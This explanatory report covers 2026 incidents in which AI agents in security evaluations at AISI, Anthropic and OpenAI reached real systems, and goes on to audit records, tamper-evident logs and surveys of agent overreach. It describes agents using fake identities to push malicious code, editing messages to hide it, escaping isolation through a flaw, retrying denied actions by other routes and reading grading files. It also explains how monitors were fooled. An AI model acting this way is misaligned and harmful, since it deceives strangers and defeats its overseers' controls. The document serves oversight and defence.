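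The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what frontier models can do. Between 25 and 28 July, a few days after OpenAI's disclosure, it ran seven models through a total of 122 attempts at a security challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations on the live internet, across 10 of those attempts.

AISI had deliberately opened the connection so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also arranged for the developers' filters against cyberattacks to be switched off. The agents used access that AISI had given them, but for a purpose it had not considered. None of them tried to break out of the isolated machines they ran on.

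In the most serious run, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created false identities to pressure a maintainer and, after somebody objected publicly, edited its earlier messages to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. According to Willison, who reproduces part of AISI's technical report, the agent seems to have wrongly believed that the project was connected with its task. A suspicious member of the public also ran some of the code in an isolated environment, to which the agent briefly had access. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledges that in several cases only somebody's vigilance prevented it.

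On the morning of 28 July, while the activity was still going on, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and within an hour it had ended every run. AISI's detection was much faster than Anthropic's, where the earliest incident went unnoticed for about seven months. But AISI had no monitor that followed the test itself and was relying on general network monitoring, which flagged the traffic after the agent had already approached several people.

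The results differ sharply by model. AISI gives the number of runs for two of the seven and reports that both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so the rest can be calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These runs were not independent. One agent left messages on GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. AISI says that the 19 actions belong to a few connected lines of activity, most of them started by one agent. The gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is still large, but nine affected runs are weaker evidence than nine independent ones would be.

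An agent's credential reach can also grow during a run. The studio could list every request its API would accept with the tokens it had issued, but Mythos 5 registered new accounts for itself in both AISI's test and Anthropic's. An audit of the agent's tokens beforehand would not have shown the access it gained through those accounts.

### What the agents had not been told

AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors. Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' legal news service, mentions three of them: AISI had disabled some of the developers' safeguards, had deliberately provided internet access, and had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. AISI's summary adds that the challenge was hard, and that in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended limits. The faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation,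 because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

AISI printed the prompt in an appendix. From it, Schneier (2026) concludes in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models seem to have found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them.

He has a point about task authority, because AISI had told the agents to solve the challenge, given them internet access, and listed no exceptions. It is hard to name an instruction they disobeyed. But the attack was outside any engagement scope, since the maintainer had not agreed to take part, and GitHub has confirmed that some of the activity violated its terms of service. A human tester given the same prompt would be expected to know that the attack was off limits, even without a written rule against deceiving strangers.

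AISI says it had not been clear before that models with alignment training, which is meant to give a model acceptable values and habits, needed such instructions. It was reasonable to assume they did not when models were weaker and could do little with an open connection. The drift experiments described earlier give a reason to doubt that assumption now, because their agents regularly went beyond limits that nobody had stated.

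### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In the OpenAI case, the agents ran in an isolated environment with no open connection. Several models got out through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents at Anthropic and AISI reached real systems without needing such a flaw. Because the OpenAI models used one, better configuration alone would not have stopped them.

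Public disclosures probably don't cover every incident. *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times, mentions that OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki and several other sites. OpenAI did not disclose this until Reuters reported it.

### Three ways for a test's scope to fail

Each organisation had a problem with scope, but the problems and their remedies differ. The fitness studio's test can illustrate them.

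| Failure | At the studio | In 2026 | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false statement | The firm tells the agent that only the test copy is reachable, but the live API is reachable too | Anthropic | Testing the network before each run, and giving orders instead of descriptions |
| A missing statement | The firm tells the agent to obtain a member's record and names no permitted hosts or accounts | AISI and Anthropic | A written list, which software outside the model enforces |
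| A boundary that does not hold | The firewall blocks the live API, but the agent finds a flaw in the firewall | OpenAI | A second barrier, and a monitor that can end the run |

Giving an agent false information can be worse than giving it none. If the firm tells the agent that the live API is unreachable, and the API then responds, the agent has a reason to treat the response as fake. It may then cancel real bookings because it believes they are invented. An agent told nothing about the API would not start from that false premise. Anthropic's prompts contained this kind of false statement and also left out which systems were in scope.

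Rewording the prompt may reduce the number of agents that try to get past a faulty network boundary, but it can't fix the boundary. If the prompt wrongly says that the network is isolated, a working firewall makes that statement true. This is a good reason to fix the network before the prompt.

AISI's case is harder to fix with a firewall because the agents had a legitimate use for the internet. An allow-list that included GitHub so that agents could download tools would also have let them submit malicious code there, since both kinds of request go to the same host. AISI could have kept copies of common tools on its own network, or used a proxy that allowed downloads and blocked uploads. Either would have kept most of the realism AISI wanted.

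### Why the two rates can't be compared

Anthropic's July figures give a rate of 6 in 141,006, or about 0.004%. AISI's give 10 in 122, or about 8.2%, almost 2,000 times as high. These rates don't show that AISI's tests were 2,000 times as dangerous, or that Anthropic's models rarely reach real systems.

Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, while AISI counted runs in which an agent took any unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The most serious attempts in AISI's count failed. By Anthropic's standard, AISI's total would be much lower than ten.

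The denominators differ even more. AISI's 122 runs all came from one evaluation and had an open connection. Anthropic's 141,006 runs covered many exercises and models. Claude could have obtained access in all of them, but in most it presumably had no reason to try. As with the benchmark rates, the overall figure depends on how often the dangerous conditions arose.

Anthropic doesn't say in how many runs the connection was open and the flag out of reach. If there were 141, an invented figure equal to one in a thousand of all runs, the six runs would be about 4.3% of those in which the problem could arise. The rate among those runs could therefore be substantial even though the overall rate is tiny.

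Anthropic's figure is also out of date, because the fourth incident came from transcripts that the first search missed. Dividing the new count of seven by the old total of 141,006 would not correct the figure, since that total leaves out those transcripts. Dividing by the 481 million transcripts in the later search would be worse, because many of them had nothing to do with security tests.

### Was it the set-up or the models?

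In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. The case for this is strong, though limited. Isolating the environments as intended would have prevented all of the attacks. Anthropic had given the models false information, and security exercises often contain realistic details, so a realistic target did not by itself indicate that something was wrong. The models had been told to break into something, and Anthropic found no sign that they pursued any goal other than capturing the flag. Willison similarly found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in AISI's test attacked real targets, given that the test had no network restrictions and the filters were off.

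By September, Anthropic had changed its explanation. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. The company also admits that what Claude wrote did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. The agents' explanations in the PocketOS and gym cases are weak evidence for the same reason.

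The best evidence for the second view is that models behave differently under the same conditions. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5, 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. A faulty set-up alone would not produce such a spread. The absolute rates are less informative, because another model was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour and because, in every run with severe harm, the tested model had correctly described at least part of the environment as fake.

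Anthropic has also found a plausible cause in its own training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on impossible tasks where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other, which employees found much more usable, and now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained more on such tasks scored about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic still doesn't claim to have found a single root cause.

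This admission is more persuasive than the July account because it goes against the company's interest. The open connection explains why an attack on a real company was possible, but not why Mythos 5 continued for well over a thousand actions after writing that the attack would be unacceptable if the internet were real. It also doesn't explain why most of AISI's agents, which had the same access, did nothing similar.

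Operational failures are still the first concern for someone planning a test, because a tester can check a firewall in advance but not how a model will interpret an ambiguous clue after 20 hours of work. The OpenAI case is the exception, because the models defeated a boundary the testers had put in place.

### What the organisations changed

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes what the company did before resuming the evaluations. A new classifier checks for attempts to probe or leave the test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the tool call before the harness runs it, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation.

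Outside organisations that test unreleased models without the usual filters now have to commit to a set of practices:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and its only outside connection is to the model. The tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the evaluation, the tester has the model itself look for ways out, under close supervision and without internet access.
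- The tester confirms that the task has a solution.
- Every prompt states which targets and actions are in scope and where the network boundary lies.
- A monitor that has been given the scope follows the run, and ends it if the agent goes outside.

Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction remains valid even if somebody has left the connection open, which would make the claim false. The experiment with reminders suggests that this wording will not be enough in a run of thousands of actions, so the monitor and the network have to provide most of the protection.

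Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the incidents, but it built them with those incidents in mind. Two older systems better show how well a monitor handles unexpected behaviour. One is the classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which denies risky actions when the agent runs without step-by-step approval. It would have denied 66% of the actions by Mythos 5 and 55% of those by Opus 4.7, but only 7% of those by the internal research model, whose run looked more like an ordinary exercise. When denied, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action another way.

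The other system reviews transcripts afterwards. It flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's written reasoning, which called everything a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the system flagged about 50%. A rule that compares each request with a list of permitted hosts would not have this weakness, because it doesn't use the agent's reasoning.

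AISI is adding detailed network controls, which its other evaluations already had, to its security tests, and will require testers to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default. It is also introducing monitors that can block an action during a run, checking that tasks can be solved in the intended way, and auditing past evaluations for behaviour it may have missed.

Both organisations asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review. AISI was still working out the terms when it published its report in August. In September, Anthropic signed an agreement for an initial eight weeks that gave METR access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. On 15 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal systems and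 allowed METR to publish assessments of risks and incidents without its approval, apart from limited redactions.

Nearly everything known about the four Anthropic incidents comes from Anthropic, which has released the full transcript of only one. METR does not appear to have published any findings from the investigation of the incidents yet. Its 5 November report on the company covers Anthropic's use of AI in its own research and is separate from that investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

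## Observation of deployed agents: audit records, measurements and surveys

Anthropic took months to find the earliest incident in its test runs, even though it had kept transcripts of them. Someone investigating an ordinary deployed agent often has less evidence, perhaps only the log of the API that the agent called, which may not show that an agent was involved.

### One record for one cancellation

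An audit record is a stored account of who asked for a call, under what authority, what the agent sent and what came back. A stranger should be able to reconstruct the action from it. For the Thursday yoga class at the fitness studio, the record could look like this:

| Field | Entry | What an investigator cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Member 4417 | Whose authority the agent used |
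| Agent and version | Assistant 3.2, with the model's name and version | Which software to examine |
| Task | "Cancel my Thursday class" | Whether the call fits the request |
| Credential identifier | Token no. 58, with bookings.write | Which token to revoke |
| Policy decision | Allowed by rule 2 of policy version 7 | Whether anything checked the call |
| Request | DELETE /bookings/87 | Which booking the agent tried to cancel |
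| Response | Success | Whether the API accepted the call |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 18:04:12 UTC | What happened before and after |
| Trace and parent | Trace 7c1, event 1 (the member's instruction) | What led to the call |

A provider can change the model behind a name. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), a framework for auditing agents, therefore stores both the model name that the harness requested and the one that the provider reported.

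*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between an action that a log covers and one that an investigator can recover. A log that lists a database query without its arguments covers the query, but nobody can tell from it what the agent looked up. The paper also proves that if a rule depends on a field that the log always omits, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events it contains. At the studio, a log of 10,000 cancellations without the members' instructions would not show whether any one cancellation was authorised.

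Current proposals require less than the table does. The June version of the AIMS draft on agent identity (Kasselman, 2026) sets a minimum that includes the agent, the user it acts for, the resource, the action, the authorisation decision and the time. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that this minimum leaves out the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. The omission might not matter with the studio's REST API, because the address of the resource contains the number 87. But with a GraphQL API like the one at Bird's gym, every call goes to the same address, so the record might show only that the agent cancelled something.

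### A click and a call that look the same

Suppose the studio's API logs only the user, the request and the result:

```
18:04:12   member 4417   DELETE /bookings/87   success
18:09:40   member 4417   DELETE /bookings/61   success
```

The assistant made one of these requests and the member made the other by pressing a button in the studio's app, but the log doesn't show which is which. If the member complains that she never cancelled her spinning class, the studio can't tell whether she forgot or the assistant overreached. The log would distinguish the two requests if the token named the agent as the actor and the API stored that claim.

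Shared credentials make actions harder to trace. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes organisations that give all their employees the same token for a tool server. Every action then appears under one identity, so an investigator can't identify the user or the agent behind it.

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, the harness in the gym and inbox cases, found that a sub-agent's transcript can label an instruction as coming from the "user" when another agent wrote it. To find the real source, an investigator has to match the transcript with the parent agent's record of starting the sub-agent.

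### Following a task across services

A cancellation can pass through several systems, each with its own log. Tracing connects them. The first component creates a trace identifier and sends it with every request, and each later component stores it along with the number of the event that led to its own action. If the assistant delegates the cancellation to a booking agent, the combined trace might be:

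```
trace 7c1
1   member           "Cancel my Thursday class"
2   assistant        GET /bookings                     parent 1
3   assistant        asks booking agent to cancel 87   parent 1
4   booking agent    DELETE /bookings/87               parent 3
5   studio's API     offers the place to the waitlist  parent 4
```

In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose that the user's software, the agent and the service each write their own records. The service should record the request as it arrived, not as the agent described it. They also call for separate records of delegation and of every change in permissions, so that an auditor can work out what authority the agent had at any moment. At the studio, these records would show when the assistant gained bookings.write and whether it later lost that permission.

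Existing web standards can carry a trace identifier, but Kuehlewind and Birkholz say these standards need to be extended to cover identity, delegation and permissions. A trace also breaks if one service drops the identifier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns responsibility for keeping agents' records coherent to whoever runs the layer that coordinates the agents. This is workable within one company, but harder when no contract requires the studio, the assistant's developer and the payment firm to share logs.

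### Keeping secrets out of the record

A complete log can itself be a security risk, because anyone who reads it can use any working tokens it contains. The newsletter writer mrdecentralize (2026) reports that an MCP integration from Splunk, which makes log-analysis software, wrote credentials into a log. Kasselman recommends storing a token's identifier or its hash instead of the token. A hash is a short value computed from the token, and in practice nobody can recover a long random token from it.

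Hashing doesn't protect short or predictable data. Someone who finds the hash of a phone number can hash every possible number until one matches. The studio should therefore leave a member's medical note out of the log, or encrypt it and restrict who holds the key.

Deleting old data can conflict with keeping an unbroken record. *aiAuthZ* (2026) avoids this by encrypting the contents of calls and storing them separately from the facts about each decision. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted contents but keeps the rest of the row. An auditor can still confirm that a decision took place and what it was, but can no longer read the original message.

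### What happens when someone alters an entry

A hash chain makes later changes visible. Each entry contains a hash computed from its own content and the previous entry's hash. In aiAuthZ, for example, the content includes a sequence number, so a gap in the numbering is also visible.

Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, but a simpler one can illustrate the arithmetic. This example multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the number of the cancelled booking and keeps the last two digits. With a starting value of 10, the first entry, for booking 87, gives 3 × 10 + 87 = 117, so its hash is 17. Suppose somebody later changes the second entry to hide the cancellation of booking 61.

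| Entry | Original booking | Original hash | Altered booking | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 17 | 87 | 17 |
| 2 | 61 | 12 | 62 | 13 |
| 3 | 140 | 76 | 140 | 79 |

If the forger changes only the booking number, the stored hash of 12 no longer matches the content. If the forger also replaces 12 with 13, the third entry fails, because its stored hash of 76 depends on the old value. The forger can go on to replace 76 with 79, and the chain will then be consistent again. It will still differ from the original if another organisation holds a copy of the last hash, 76. (The toy function would be easy to defeat by choosing numbers that give the same result, which SHA-256 makes infeasible.)

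An outside copy is essential against anyone who can rewrite the whole log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) periodically copies hashes from a local hash chain to a blockchain, but a log kept by a separate company would serve the same purpose. Digital signatures let an auditor check which key signed an entry. If the agent's software holds that key, a valid signature shows only that the software signed the entry.

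*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a separate component that signs every call requiring a credential and writes the audit record at the same time. It records refused calls as well as allowed ones. Every service that receives a call also receives the latest hash of the log, so many parties hold evidence of the log's state. The component also emits a signed signal at regular intervals, so an administrator who stops the component leaves a visible gap. It can't observe actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file, so it labels these as reported by the agent's own software.

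### What the chain cannot prove

A chain protects the entries that somebody wrote, but it doesn't show that they were true or that nothing was left out. The studio example illustrates Zhao's proof. In one possible history, the assistant cancels only booking 87. In another, it cancels 87 and 61 but records only the first. The two logs are identical, including every hash and signature, so no method of reading them can distinguish the two histories.

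Refuting a claim about an agent takes less evidence than supporting it. In Zhao's invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The mail system's records show that the agent sent a document to a press address, but the firm's authorisation server has no record of an approval. If the server's log is complete, that one email refutes the claim. To support the claim, the firm would have to match every email that left its mail system with an approval.

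In the same example, the agent's log contained a confirmation from the user's chat window. Zhao doesn't count it as authorisation, because the agent's own interface wrote it. Kasselman likewise forbids agents to treat such a confirmation as sufficient by itself. This seems sensible, although for a small business the chat window may be the only place where anyone approves anything.

### Tests of whether investigators can rely on the records

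In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and models can reconstruct a run from its record. They ran five harnesses on 14 programming tasks and gave the records to models from three vendors. The models correctly named the fault behind the task in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they had only the final code. Ordinary logs evidently help show what went wrong.

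They are much less useful for detecting a false record. The researchers altered 115 records in one place each, checked that the changes were not obvious, and presented the altered and clean copies separately.

| Reader | Altered records identified | Clean records wrongly called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
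| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini also rejected many clean records, which makes its 85% less impressive. A hash chain did no better when the harness wrote inaccurate records. Dai and colleagues made one harness omit a reply from its record in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in another 14. The chain verified all 28 records, as it should have, because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

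Records can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, rejected some replies in which the model made several tool calls at once, and saved neither the replies nor the rejections. This affected 19 of its 28 runs in one part of the study, but the saved records looked complete.

Comparing the harness's record with a second one outside its control exposed most alterations. The researchers logged all traffic between harness and model, along with every program started and file changed, then checked this log and the harness's record against each other. With rules fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records, though the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3.5% (at 95% confidence). In an earlier set, it found 109 of 115 alterations but flagged 37 of 115 clean records until the researchers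 added further exceptions.

These were programming tasks of at most seven minutes, so the exact rates may not carry over to agents that call web APIs. The method should carry over, and it may be easier to apply there because the API already keeps a log that the agent doesn't write. If the assistant's record shows one cancellation and the studio's log shows two from the same token, the second cancellation needs to be explained. This comparison requires the API to log more than the user's name.

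*AgentSpy* (2026) records agents from outside by observing their network traffic and every program they start. It found that even among runs that passed all their tests, 18% included activity unrelated to the task, and in 7% the agent read the grading files.

Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log, and the other 13 did not. Language models made these judgements from the source code. Two models from different vendors agreed on 15 of the 16 frameworks, but people did not check the models' answers to this particular question.

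Delay doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to keeping audit records. Nian and colleagues report that a policy check that also wrote signed, chained records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. A model usually takes at least a second to respond.

### Logging standards

No finished standard yet defines an audit record for an agent's API call. The main documents are at different stages:

| Document | Status | Content |
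|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Law; the duty starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system | High-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft since late August 2026 | Logging for AI systems |
| prEN 18229-1 | Awaiting approval in late September 2026 | European standard on logging for AI |
| AIMS | IETF working-group draft, September 2026 | Minimum fields and tamper-evident records |
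| Agent Audit Trail | Individual IETF draft, revised in August 2026 | Record format with a hash chain |
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz's architecture | Individual IETF draft, May 2026 | Linked records from user, agent and service |

AIMS was an individual draft in June and has since advanced. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) offers the most concrete format for audit records, with required fields for the agent's identity, its action and the outcome, and optional signatures.

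The EU rule is broader than any of the technical drafts but less specific. Agent Flight Recorder notes that the rule doesn't require cryptographic protection, and Zhao adds that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. The rule also covers only high-risk systems, which probably excludes an assistant that books gym classes.

### Measurements of public tool servers

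Researchers can measure some features of deployed systems without seeing anyone's logs. In the largest academic study of this kind, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used search engines built for security researchers to find possible MCP servers, then contacted each one to confirm that it was live. This left 7,973 servers. In a manual check of 100, one was not a real MCP server.

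*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) instead sampled 179 addresses from two public registries. A third set of figures is weaker evidence because the blog IAMDevBox repeats them from an unnamed analysis of open-source code.

| Source | What it counted | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | None 40.55%; OAuth 30.45%; fixed token or API key 29.00% |
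| *Characterizing Network Centralization* | Servers on commercial hosting platforms, within a sample of 179 addresses | OAuth 94.6% |
| IAMDevBox | More than 5,200 open-source servers | Fixed API key 53%; OAuth 8.5% |

The percentages for OAuth range from 8.5% to 94.6%, mostly because the studies counted different things. Published code includes servers that developers run on their own computers, where OAuth is often unnecessary. Servers on commercial platforms can get OAuth from the platform, so their developers don't have to write it. Each figure counts a popular server and an abandoned one equally, so none measures the share of agents' calls that use OAuth.

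The 40.55% of servers without authentication should be interpreted with similar caution. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of these servers, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's internal customer database, which exposed more than 5,000 records by mistake. Serious exposure therefore happens, but the finding does not show that two in five businesses with an MCP server have left their data open.

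Servers that use OAuth can be insecure too. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. The 119 were 4.9% of the OAuth servers in the study, and the researchers chose them because they let new clients register automatically. Flaws in that registration affected 96.6% of them. Servers without automatic registration can't have those flaws, so the share of all OAuth servers with a flaw could be considerably lower.

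There is much less evidence on how broad deployed agents' permissions are. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of public MCP tools, but this covers what developers have published, not which tools people have installed or what their tokens permit. The closest direct measurement comes from MiniScope, which found excess permissions in six of nine commercial connectors, a very small sample.

Outside researchers will find it hard to measure what deployed servers permit. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* found that automated security analysis could not examine 82.9% of the servers it reached. Login requirements block researchers along with other unauthorized users, so outsiders will see less of what servers permit as more of them add authentication. Operators could publish the missing figures themselves, such as the share of active tokens that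 can delete records.

### Collections of incidents

The most often quoted figure for harm by agents without an attacker comes from the security company Cyera. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with Claude Opus 4.7, and reviewed the results by hand. They count 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, of which 188 involved direct harm and no outside attacker.

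The examples are useful, but the total is hard to interpret. The three categories of harm contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, which add up to 218, not 188 or 344. One passage gives 22 cases of data exposure, while another mentions 18 cases of data loss among the smallest groups. The collection also mixes different kinds of failure. In one case, a publicly accessible database or API exposed customer records from an AI customer-service platform at Sears Home Services, which looks like an ordinary storage mistake rather than an agent's action. Another case is the PocketOS deletion, which the article describes as permanent data loss, although Railway recovered the data.

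Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. They link the rise to the wider use of coding agents, which is plausible, but greater press interest or more people posting complaints on the public forums that the collection draws on could produce a similar rise. They believe many cases never become public, particularly those involving exposed data or excessive permissions. Cyera sells products to control AI agents, so it has an interest in the problem looking large, but the under-reporting it describes is very likely real.

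The AI Incident Database, one of the public databases behind such collections, groups similar later cases as variants of the first one instead of listing them separately. This is reasonable for a catalogue of types of failure, but the number of entries can stay the same while the number of failures grows.

The OECD's monitor, another of the sources that Cyera used, draws on news articles and labels much of its text as AI-generated. Its entry on the gym case, *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation*, states the cancellation as fact, whereas the AI Incident Database uses "reportedly". The monitor also includes hazards that haven't harmed anyone, so its entries can't all be counted as incidents. For example, OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026) covers a security company's prediction about agents and notes that the article reports no harm.

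### Surveys of organisations

Surveys could reveal failures that never become public. The available figures come from industry. Claw Times reports on a Cloud Security Alliance paper of 21 April 2026, produced with Token Security. In it, 65% of organisations said that AI agents had caused at least one cybersecurity incident in the previous 12 months. The consequences included data exposure (61%), operational disruption (43%) and unintended actions in business processes (41%). Yet 68% of respondents were highly confident in their visibility.

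Unintended actions are the closest match to overreach. If the 41% refers to organisations that had an incident, it corresponds to about 27% of all respondents. Either figure is a share of organisations, not of tasks, so a company with one unintended action in a million calls counts the same as a company with one every day.

The result of a survey like this depends heavily on its wording, since a respondent might count a leaked password, a failed script or an agent that closed the wrong support ticket as an incident. The confidence figure measures opinion. An organisation that logs only usernames could sincerely report good visibility, because nothing in a log like the studio's two-line example shows that information is missing. It would be better to ask whether the organisation could produce the instruction behind a given agent action from last week.

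No academic or official survey seems to ask organisations about agents' permissions, logging and overreach together. A government statistics office could add a few such questions to an existing business survey, with a random sample and published wording. The answers would still depend on what the respondents' own systems had recorded.

### Measuring overreach in use

Server studies can show how common configurations such as fixed API keys are. They can't show how often agents overreach, because that requires comparing each action with the authority the agent was given. Suppose the studio's log shows 10,000 cancellations by assistants in a month and 30 members complain. The complaint rate is 0.3%, but the overreach rate may differ because some members won't have noticed a missing booking and others may have forgotten what they asked for.

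If the assistants also stored each member's instruction, reviewers could examine a random sample of 1,000 tasks for overreach. If they found it in 20, the estimated rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.2% to 3.1%. No published study appears to have done this with agents in ordinary use. The instructions would contain personal information, so members would have to agree to the review, and those who agreed might use their assistants differently from those who didn't. Reviewers would also need a rule for judging vague requests before they started, since "sort out my bookings this week" could reasonably cover the spinning class.
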